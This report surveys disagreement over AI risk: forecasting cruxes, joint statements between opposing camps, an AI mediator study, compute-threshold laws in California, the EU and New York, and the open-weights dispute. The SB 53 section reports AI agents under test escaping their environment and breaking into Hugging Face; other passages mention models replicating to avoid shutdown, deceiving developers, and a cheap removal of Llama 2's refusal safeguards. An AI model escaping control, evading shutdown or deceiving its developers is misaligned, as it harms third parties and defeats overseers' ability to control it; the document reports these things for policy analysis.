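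The concerned group lowered its estimate by five points, but many participants did not attribute their changes to anything they heard in the project. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main obstacle to agreement. However, one reader noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the first point on the concerned group's own list, that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right.

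The participants' main task was to find cruxes, questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts the most. One of the strongest was whether METR (an organisation that tests AI models) or a similar group would find that a model could replicate on its own and avoid shutdown. But the Forecasting Research Institute calculated that even one of the best cruxes would narrow the 22.7-point gap between the median pair of opponents by only about 1.2 points.

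A crux can change both sides' estimates without bringing them closer together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a concerned participant starts at 20% and a sceptic at 0.12%. If METR found the ability, they would move to 29% and 0.3%. If it did not, they would move to 14% and 0.1%. Finding the ability would therefore widen the gap from about 20 points to almost 29, even though both estimates would rise. This is less of a problem for bargaining, because the two could still make commitments conditional on the test result.

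Most of the other cruxes mattered to only one group. The concerned participants wanted to know the outcome of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. The sceptics were more interested in lethal technologies and in demonstrations of AI systems seeking power. Near-term economic effects, though often discussed, were not strong cruxes for either group.

The institute concluded that the disagreement was often connected to wider worldviews. Sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started by observing that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. Its members also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum thought this reliance on theory might have nothing to do with worldview, because anyone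 who predicts a break with all precedent has to argue from theory. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that people who work on AI risk have a motive to believe arguments that make their work important.

Both groups also said they would learn a lot from whether their peers changed their minds. This could be identity-protective reasoning, but it is also sensible to take note when well-informed colleagues change their views.

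### Forecasts since 2023

Experts and superforecasters have since given similar answers to some broader questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a panel surveyed in April and May 2026. The median expert and the median superforecaster both saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence existed. If that happened, experts expected it in 2050 and superforecasters in 2047.

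The panel also rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale that puts electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. In nine months the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between them halved. The public's average barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25.

This does not mean that the two sides from 2023 have resolved their disagreement. The panel's experts include economists and industry leaders, whereas the institute chose the 2023 participants for their strong disagreement about extinction. Impact is also a different question from extinction. The panel answers surveys instead of debating, so new AI models probably moved its forecasts more than persuasion did.

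The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked forecasts from 2022 on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall.

Even agreement about how fast AI will advance might not settle much. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. Experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they differed on how very capable AI would affect it, and much less because they differed on the pace of progress. Disagreement was also greater within the groups than between them. On policy, 71.8% of economists supported retraining workers but only 13.7% supported a job guarantee, while the public supported both kinds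 of measure.

### The reasoning behind opinions

Koçak and colleagues also found that disputes over AI risk are mostly about causes and forecasts, but they analysed podcasts rather than bringing opponents together. They first released the study in December 2025, and the September 2026 revision covers episodes up to March 2026. A DeepSeek model and an Anthropic model separately extracted each guest's conclusions and the stated and unstated premises behind them. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then compared the two versions with the source and produced the final one. Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation.

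Some kinds of claim made up a larger share of the root disagreements, which do not depend on any other disagreement, than of all the premises. On existential risk, forecasts' share of the root disagreements was more than twice their share of the premises, while the share for present and past facts was only about half as large. On employment, forecasts made up almost half of the root disagreements and values only 6.7%.

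One pair in the employment debate was Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio. Both expect AI to eliminate jobs. They disagree about whether the gains will be widely shared and whether displaced workers will recover without deliberate policy, and evidence could help answer both questions. They also disagree about whether a change that is good on average calls for urgent action to help the people it harms, which is a question of values. OpenAI made the model that produced the final version of Altman's argument.

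One objection is that a study of transcripts would miss people's values, because people leave them unspoken. Koçak and colleagues accept that speakers leave values unstated more often than any other kind of premise (42.5% of the time), but they say their method recovers them. They also point out that participants in the adversarial collaboration had months to bring up their values, and the dispute was still found to be about causes and forecasts. This second defence is weaker, because the talks lasted eight weeks and the institute had asked participants to explain a gap between two probabilities. Participants would have been more likely to discuss values if it had asked them how much surveillance or delay they would accept to reduce the risk.

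According to the study, disagreements about forecasts and causes may turn into conflicts of identity and value, which evidence would do less to resolve.

### Texts that opponents wrote together

Opponents who disagree about the size of the risk may still agree on what to do next. In October 2024, Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo jointly published *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* in TIME, although they still disagreed about SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill that the governor had vetoed a few weeks earlier. Ball was then at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI and ran the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the development of AI.

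They proposed that frontier developers tell the public when a model first reaches a major new capability, and publish the goals and principles they train models to follow. Developers would also publish their safety cases, which explain why they think a model will not cause a catastrophe. They also proposed protecting employees who report extreme risks or violations of the law, using the wording of SB 1047 as a starting point for these protections.

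Ball and Kokotajlo argued that a public that was not kept informed might pass harmful laws or fail to act when it should. People who fear bad regulation and people who fear too little regulation therefore have a reason to support the same measures, much as in an incompletely theorised agreement. But the proposal left open whether each measure would be a law or a voluntary promise. It also did not require regulators to approve the safety cases, so a company could announce a dangerous capability and release the model anyway.

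Kokotajlo also took part in the second joint text. He co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and quickly becomes superintelligent. That same month, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay in which they predict that AI will change the economy gradually, as electricity did. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, brought the two groups together and drafted a joint statement, which they revised until it represented their views. The statement, published in Asterisk as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, has eleven points, condensed here. "Strong AGI" in these points means AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, but faster and more cheaply.

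| What both groups accept | What they still dispute |
|---|---|
| AI is a normal technology before strong AGI, but strong AGI in the next decade would not be | Whether strong AGI is likely within a decade |
| AI may soon match experts on most existing benchmarks and still fail at booking a flight in 2029 | How well benchmarks measure practical usefulness |
| AI will matter at least as much as the internet | Whether something far more important will quickly follow |
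| Nobody has solved alignment, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned | Whether other controls would work on strong AGI |
| AI should not control critical systems at present | Whether it might one day be safe to hand over such decisions |
| Developers should be open about safety, independent auditors should test models, and whistleblowers need stronger protection | Nothing stated |
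| Governments need the expertise to follow AI development | Nothing stated |
| The spread of AI through the economy is generally good | Nothing stated |
| Rapid improvement of AI in secret would be dangerous | Whether automating AI research would lead to an explosion in capabilities |

The statement grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, where members of both groups looked for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. The forecasters had a similar result in 2023, when questions that would resolve by 2030 explained little of their disagreement. This helps anyone drafting rules for the next few years, since the two sides can support the same rules while expecting very different futures.

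The statement does not mention a pause, compute thresholds or open weights. It calls for audits without saying what should happen to a model that fails one. These omissions reflect a disagreement over where to intervene. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, so policymakers should worry less about how fast developers improve it. *AI 2027* predicts that the most dangerous acceleration will happen inside the companies, when AI automates AI research.

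Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a middle position between the two worldviews would be coherent, and they think common ground on policy matters more than shared beliefs. They have also found moderated conversations more useful than written rebuttals, because people can answer each other immediately. It is also easier to ask stupid questions if the conversation is private and edited before publication.

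### Citizens and an AI mediator

Ordinary citizens have less reputation to defend than people who have made famous forecasts. In 2023 Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which James Fishkin directs, held a deliberative poll on generative AI with about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. They surveyed participants before and after the discussions. However, the questions concerned how chatbots should treat their users, a subject in which Meta has a commercial interest, and did not cover whether governments should restrict the development of frontier models.

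A British experiment gives more detailed evidence about how groups reach agreement, though on other political subjects. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Most of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind, which has an interest in showing that AI is useful. Over 5,000 people took part, usually in groups of five, and discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

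Each participant first wrote an opinion in private. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each participant would rank them. The system used these predictions in a simulated election to pick the best drafts. The participants then ranked these drafts and criticised the winner in writing. The system produced revised statements for them to rank again, so they never had to argue with each other directly.

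In 75 of the groups, a sixth person with some training wrote a competing statement and was promised a bonus if the group preferred it. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The human mediators were amateurs and their statements did not go through a round of criticism, so the result is weak evidence of how the machine would compare with a professional.

The researchers also measured whether groups became less divided. Their index is the percentage on one side of a question minus the percentage on the other, so a 3–2 split scores 20 and a 4–1 split scores 60. It rose by about eight points on average, equivalent to one person joining the majority in every five discussions. In one set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Another 75 groups, whose members only read and rated each other's opinions, showed no such change, so exposure to opposing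 views was not enough to reduce division.

Minorities made up 29% of participants on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the machine's first statements, in proportion to their numbers, and 0.36 in the revised ones. Participants' opinions still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

The researchers then recruited 200 people who were representative of the British population for three weekly online sessions. Afterwards, agreement that Britain should try to reduce its prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for easier entry for asylum seekers rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. Similar sessions might also fail to change views on an AI question that had become a mark of political identity.

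The sessions had no expert witnesses, and the system does not check facts, so a group that starts with a false belief may end up agreeing on it. Tessler and colleagues add that people may endorse a statement they do not fully agree with because they think the process was fair. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support the human relationships on which democratic participation depends. The researchers concede that private exchanges with a machine do little to build these relationships. The method may therefore do nothing to reduce people's dislike of the other side.

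### Who agrees to talk

People who volunteer for such talks may be the ones who need them least. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) reports that scholars who took part in adversarial collaborations most often gained a deeper understanding of the problem and seldom produced a clear winner. But the sample included only scholars who had completed one, and those who refused or gave up might have answered differently. The joint texts have a similar bias. Ball and Kokotajlo had found wide areas of agreement in private before they wrote theirs.

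The objection that willing participants are easier to persuade than most people has less force against the 2023 forecasting project, because its main result was that participants hardly changed their views. The institute chose people who disagreed strongly, and each spent at least 25 hours on the project. If the objection is right, most people would be expected to converge even less.

Random selection reduces self-selection among citizens, although people can still decline an invitation. A better test would be to pay members of opposed camps to attend, record who refuses, and randomly assign those who accept either to mediated talks or to a comparison group that only reads the other side's arguments.

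A political agreement does not require every activist to attend the talks, but those who stay away can still punish the people who negotiate for them. A year after his article with Kokotajlo, Ball complained that accelerationists and safetyists defined themselves by opposing each other. The forecasters had said they would learn from seeing their peers change their minds, so a group might follow if enough of its respected members did so first, though two people writing an article together are probably too few.

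## Laws triggered by training compute

Legislators can't leave out everything they disagree about, as people writing a joint statement about AI can, because a law must specify which companies it covers and what happens if they disobey. The European Union, California and New York all used a compute threshold to decide which companies to cover. California offers something close to a controlled comparison, because the same state senator, Scott Wiener, steered bills on frontier models to the same governor, Gavin Newsom, in 2024 and 2025. Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, and signed the second, SB 53.

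### Why legislators count operations

Compute appeals to legislators mainly because developers can estimate it before a model exists, when nobody can measure how dangerous the model will be. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, call it the best measure currently available for this purpose. They add that the company supplying the computing power can check the figure without learning the developer's secrets.

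A threshold also exempts small firms, because large training runs are expensive. One A100, a chip made by Nvidia, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. A company with 10,000 of them would need about five weeks to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, and about a year to reach the 10^26 threshold in California and New York. Newer chips are faster, but runs of this size are still too expensive for most universities and start-ups.

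Heim and Koessler want regulators to use the threshold only as a first filter. A company whose model exceeded it would notify the government and test the model, and the results would help determine what precautions the company had to take. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly uses compute thresholds to identify models that deserve a closer look, and capability thresholds to help decide when a model needs more safeguards. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 largely followed this pattern. It required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations and share the results of safety tests, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

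### What the count misses

Better algorithms erode a compute threshold, and the free-market Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* says that their efficiency often doubles every 16 months. At that rate, a model that takes 4 × 10^26 operations to train today would take 0.5 × 10^26 in four years, and a developer could then train an equally capable model without triggering California's law. In a 2024 critique quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the researcher Sara Hooker called fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

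Meanwhile, the compute used in the largest training runs has been growing about fourfold a year, so more models cross a fixed threshold, including some that regulators may come to consider harmless. A threshold can therefore become too strict and too lax at the same time. Heim and Koessler accept that regulators may need to raise or lower it.

A developer can also improve a model after the main training run. Heim and Koessler report that fine-tuning, a shorter round of training, usually takes about 1% as much computation as the main run. Yet such improvements can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. At the top of that range, a model trained with 10^25 operations would perform like one trained with 2 × 10^26, although its official count would hardly have changed. Heim and Koessler still recommend counting only the main run, because many firms may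 fine-tune the same model. The EU's AI Act suggests counting later training as well, and National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that New York does the same.

None of these laws counts the computation a model uses to answer a question. Developers now get better answers by letting models reason for longer or try many times. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers immediately might take only 10^24 in a model that uses these methods. The lower figure is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends including the computation used to answer questions in the measure. But the amount depends on how customers use the model, so nobody can count it before release, and one of the main reasons for choosing training compute was that it can be measured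 early.

Some risky models already fall below the compute threshold. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that California's threshold did not cover the latest models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

The two sides of this technical argument disagree less than they seem to. Even defenders of compute thresholds call compute a crude proxy, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which helped shape SB 53, says useful thresholds must be "pragmatic compromises" between what matters and what people can measure. Since both sides expect a fixed number to go out of date, who can change it and how quickly matters a great deal.

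### SB 1047

SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of over $100 million. Developers would have had to assess whether a model could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure, write and follow a safety plan, and hire an outside auditor every year. They would also have had to report safety incidents and be able to shut down models under their control. Companies that rented out computing power for such training would have had duties too. The attorney general could have sued developers that broke the rules, and CSET's *California's Approach to AI Governance* describes the possible fines as substantial.

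Legislators softened the bill in August 2024, partly at Anthropic's request. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models within an existing state agency would oversee the rules, instead of a new agency, as Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reported. Developers who made false safety statements would no longer risk prosecution for perjury. The attorney general could no longer sue for negligent safety practices before they had caused harm, but could still ask a court to stop a dangerous activity. People who fine-tuned another company's model would take on a developer's duties only if they spent more than $10 million doing so. This last change was for start-ups and researchers who build on open weights, some of whom still feared the bill.

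According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the bill's co-sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, a youth-led campaign group. Labour organisations, some technology companies and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it. CFO Dive also noted support from Hollywood. After the August changes, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google, Meta, several business associations and eight Californian members of Congress opposed it. The eight were all Democrats, like Wiener and Newsom, so the dispute did not follow party lines.

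The two sides described the bill very differently. Opponents called the dangers it addressed "hypothetical" or "science fiction", and Wiener later told the San Francisco news site Mission Local that he and his allies had been labelled "doomers" and "decels". The head of the California Chamber of Commerce, whose members include technology companies, said in the Chamber's statement on the veto that the bill would have stifled innovation and endangered the state's position as a global hub.

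Supporters replied that critics had misread the bill. In its analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection blamed "misconception" and said the requirements were "not onerous", since companies already claimed to do much of what the bill asked. It also denied that downloaded models would contain a kill switch, since the shutdown duty applied only to models the developer controlled. The committee was right on this point, but "not onerous" is more debatable, because a company can drop a voluntary promise that becomes expensive but can be sued for breaching a legal duty.

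Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, argued that the bill's focus on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting and would apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions. But he accepted that there was a problem to solve, and agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He wanted rules based on evidence about what the systems could do. The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, countered that the bill mostly required companies to have, disclose and follow a safety policy.

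### SB 53

Newsom then asked three academics to lead a working group on frontier models: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047, so the bill's critics could not easily dismiss the group as Wiener's allies. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reports that the bill Wiener introduced in February 2025 was mostly about protecting whistleblowers. He expanded it after the group made its recommendations.

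The working group recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". Companies would design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and others would check their claims. In the summer of 2025, SB 53 still included independent audits from 2030 and fines of up to $10 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed the cuts legislators then made "to address opposition concerns". The table compares the final bill with SB 1047.

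| | SB 1047 | SB 53 as signed | Interest the change met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs | Over 10^26 operations; main duties only if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Smaller developers avoid most of the cost |
| Safety plan | Write it, follow it and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophe | Publish it and follow it | Developers choose their own methods |
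| Outside audits | Every year | No duty | Developers save money and protect trade secrets |
| Shutdown | Duty to be able to shut down models under the developer's control | No duty | Developers avoid a technical requirement |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Developers get more time to investigate |
| Enforcement | Suits by the attorney general, with substantial fines | Suits by the attorney general, with fines of up to $1 million | Developers limit their liability |
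| Whistleblowers | Protection for employees and contractors | Protection for employees who work on serious risks | Developers face fewer potential complaints |
| Public computing cluster | Planned | Planned | No change; it would serve researchers who cannot afford their own |

Most of these changes reduced the law's burden on developers. One came closer to the bargaining Fisher and Ury recommend. Safety advocates wanted someone outside a company to know about the risks of models it used only internally, while developers did not want to publish the details. Under the compromise, large developers send summaries of these risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential. SB 53 also gave developers a small-scale form of preemption by preventing Californian cities and counties from writing their own rules for frontier models.

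Safety advocates kept public safety plans, incident reports, some whistleblower protection and a ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk in SB 53. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The three sponsors of Wiener's bill were Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, wrote that the law had traded away safety and liability provisions after industry lobbying.

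Another concession made the threshold harder to update. An earlier version of the bill let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. In the final version, the state's Department of Technology can only send the legislature recommended changes, once a year from 2027. This protects companies from a regulator who might expand the law, but it means the legislature must act to update the threshold as training becomes more efficient.

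Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that the company preferred federal rules but expected AI to advance before Washington acted, and that it liked the law's emphasis on disclosure over detailed technical requirements. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to support the law, since a company that keeps its promises benefits when its rivals have to keep the same ones. Senator Scott Wiener's office said SB 53 would write into law promises the leading companies had already made and create "a level playing field".

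Two industry associations, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, still opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce said it would oppose SB 53 unless legislators amended it, though it may not have had time to respond to the last changes. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto. In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53*, the California Governor's Office (2025) presented the law as a response to the working group's recommendations. The group's three leaders said the law moved California towards "trust but verify".

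### The first serious test

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An official from the Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. Under the law, loss of control over a model is reportable only if it causes death or injury. The law also covers models that deceive their developers in ways that make a catastrophe more likely, but not in tests designed to provoke deception.

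One of the cuts in 2025 limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that caused harm. This looked minor at the time compared with the loss of audits, but it may be part of the reason SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack.

The public learned what had happened from OpenAI and the outside investigators it chose to admit. According to Mission Local, those investigators agreed not to examine how well the company had handled the security failure. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". California had kept the disclosure part of "trust but verify" but dropped the audits that would have helped check what companies disclosed.

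Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. Nobody can check this, and he was running for Congress at the time, partly on his record on AI. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups behind both bills, made the narrower and easier to support claim that SB 1047 would have let the state start setting up mandatory audits earlier. A spokeswoman for Newsom replied that SB 53 was designed to adapt as threats changed.

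OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, then asked California to strengthen SB 53, as Constantin (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also wanted stronger protection against models that get around a developer's internal controls. These proposals addressed the gap that the attack had exposed. They also served OpenAI's interests, since the state's attorney general was investigating the company and it hoped that state laws would become the basis for a national standard.

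### The European Union

European governments had a similar argument in late 2023, while negotiating the EU's AI Act. The European Parliament wanted binding rules for the general-purpose models on which other companies build their products. France, Germany and Italy resisted, and in a joint paper that Euractiv (2023) obtained, they proposed codes of conduct with no sanctions at first. The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* explains that signing would have been voluntary, but the code would have bound any company that signed.

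Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation* reports that the three governments argued the danger lies in how people apply AI rather than in the technology itself. Newsom made much the same objection to SB 1047 a year later. The governments also had an economic interest, since Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were developing models of this kind and lobbied against strict rules. A group of AI experts warned the German government that leaving these models out would make the law a historic failure.

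In December 2023 the negotiators reached a compromise that gave each side something it had asked for and created two levels of duty. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, respect copyright and publish a summary of its training data. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", so its provider must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft and attack. The law kept codes of conduct, but as a way for companies to show that they were meeting binding duties.

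The threshold made this easier because negotiators could settle on an intermediate number, whereas there was no intermediate point between regulating the technology and regulating its uses. In December 2023, GPT-4 and perhaps Google's Gemini were the only models thought to be above 10^25, so the stricter duties would at first have fallen mainly on American companies. That advantage could not last, because if training compute grows fourfold a year, it grows tenfold in about 20 months.

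Independent experts drafted the resulting Code of Practice, which the EU published on 10 July 2025. It has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and objected that other parts would harm innovation.

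Dividing the code into chapters let xAI accept the rules on catastrophic risk while still disputing those on copyright. Under a single text, it would have had to accept or reject everything. A company that refuses a chapter must still comply with the law and find another way to show that it does.

The EU's duties took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

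The Commission soon began using these powers to send companies formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, but Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. One set concerned safety, security and independent evaluations. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Such requests come before any formal proceedings and do not mean that a company has broken the law.

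After further questions about OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said on 11 September that "in extreme cases" it could withdraw or recall models. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not previously raised this possibility over specific incidents. In October the Commission was still reviewing companies' replies. European regulators could therefore demand information from developers after the summer's incidents, while California had to rely largely on what OpenAI chose to reveal until the state's attorney general opened an investigation.

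### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. It applied to developers that had trained models with more than 10^26 operations and spent over $100 million on computation. It also covered smaller models that a compute threshold alone would miss, if a developer had spent at least $5 million training them to imitate a larger one. Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* lists an annual independent audit among its original requirements.

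Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* explains that the amendments replaced the test based on computing costs with a revenue threshold of $500 million, the same as California's, and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Hochul signed the final version in March 2026. It adopted much of California's wording, but Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* notes that developers still have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California.

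Safety advocates also gained a new oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Companies got rules much closer to the ones they already had to follow in California, which saves them some of the cost of complying with two different laws.

Both Hochul and the bill's sponsors could present this as a success. In EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, Hochul praised the "unified benchmark" shared with California, and Assemblymember Alex Bores, one of the sponsors, called the law the strongest on AI transparency in the country. The sponsors were as harsh about their opponents as Wiener's critics had been about him. Bores spoke of "AI oligarchs", and his co-sponsor Andrew Gounardes said such people were happy to put profits ahead of safety. An industry-funded campaign later tried to keep Bores out of Congress.

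Illinois's SB 315 has similar requirements and adds independent audits of whether companies comply, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Both states' laws take effect at the start of 2027, unless Congress displaces them first. Illinois adopted the kind of check that California had dropped, but its audits were still untested as of late 2026.

### Why California's second bill succeeded

The Californian comparison supports the idea that meeting the other side's interests can turn a refusal into an agreement, but it also shows that stated objections can be a poor guide to those interests. Newsom complained that SB 1047 covered only the largest models and ignored how people used them. SB 53, which he signed, is open to the same objections. It kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, reserved its main duties for companies with high revenues and still made no distinction between high-risk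 and low-risk uses. If those objections had been decisive, he would presumably have vetoed it too. The changes he accepted mostly reduced the burden on industry and followed advice from experts he had chosen, which suggests that he cared more about protecting California's AI companies and being able to point to evidence.

A simpler explanation is that SB 53 passed because it demanded less. After the veto, the advocates would have had no state law on frontier models without a new bill, so even a weak one was an improvement. Several industry groups still preferred no bill at all. Wiener needed only Newsom's consent, not theirs, so the law was not a settlement between the two camps. New York kept a shorter reporting deadline and Illinois required audits, which is some evidence that a law need not be as weak as California's. But their legislators may have faced less resistance because California's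 law was already in place.

Circumstances had also changed. By September 2025, several leading companies had signed the EU's code, including its safety chapter, so publishing a safety plan for California required less extra work than it would have a year earlier. AI models had also improved, and Wiener's office quoted the working group's finding that companies' own reports showed "concerning capability jumps". Newsom may have become more worried about the technology, or have concluded that Congress would not act. Public pressure may also have influenced him, but showing this would require polls that asked Californians the same questions about the two bills, one before the veto and one before the signing.

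The working group is the hardest factor to assess. Its report may have persuaded Newsom, or it may have given him a respectable way to sign a bill he would have accepted anyway. A comparison with New York and Illinois cannot separate these possibilities, because the three laws are not independent tests. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, says that SB 53 inspired the frameworks in both states.

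The report's contributors included people from different sides of the earlier disputes. Dean Ball, who had thought SB 53 fairly harmless, advised on the report before he joined OpenAI, and Cuéllar helped write the report before he moved to Anthropic. The contributors recommend that California expand its capacity to evaluate models and make sure it is informed of serious incidents, which would restore some of what the bill lost in 2025.

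The agreement did not make the people who had fought over SB 1047 think better of each other. "It turns out we were right, and the critics were wrong," Wiener said after the attack on Hugging Face. Most members of Congress who had signed the letter against SB 1047 declined to comment or did not reply. Two other signatories, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, said they had no regrets, and Khanna still thought the federal government should do the regulating.

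## The dispute over releasing model weights

The laws in Europe, California and New York rely on regulators being able to find a model's developer and order it to fix the model. Such orders are less effective when the weights are open, because the developer no longer controls the copies after publication. AI companies disagree with each other about publishing weights as much as they disagree with campaigners, and some companies have changed sides.

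### Why release is hard to bargain over

Nobody can recall published weights, whereas legislators can repeal a bad law and a developer can resume training after a pause. Both sides accept this. IT-Online's *Tech leaders clash over open source AI* (2026) reprints an open letter in which companies that support open weights concede that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse".

Removing a model's safeguards is also cheap. In 2023 a team from Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, spent less than $200 training one of Meta's Llama 2 models to stop refusing dangerous requests. Other safeguards, such as filters that screen users' questions, run on the supplier's servers and do not come with the weights.

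The benefits and harms of publication also fall on different people. A start-up that saves on fees knows that it gains. A hospital that criminals attack with the model's help may be in another country, and nobody can identify it in advance, so it cannot join the negotiation or be compensated. In the earlier example of audits and a single national rule, by contrast, each side could give the other something in return for its concessions.

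### Values and interests

Each group in the dispute appeals to a value that other people share, and most also have something to gain.

| Group | Value it invokes | Interest beneath it |
|---|---|---|
| Start-ups | Dispersal of power | Cheap models, and no supplier that can raise prices or cut them off |
| Academic researchers | Scientific openness | Experiments that require access to a model's parameters |
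| Chip makers | Openness and national leadership | More customers who buy hardware to run models themselves |
| Governments without a leading AI company | National independence | Control over their data and protection from foreign decisions |
| Closed laboratories | Prevention of irreversible harm | Income from selling access, which free models undercut |
| Security agencies | Prevention of harm, and accountability | The ability to trace misuse, and early access for their own work |

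In *The Future is for Everyone*, an August 2026 essay from Meta, Mark Zuckerberg argues for dispersing power. He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are today. He expects wide access to AI to improve computer security too, because defenders could use it to find and repair flaws.

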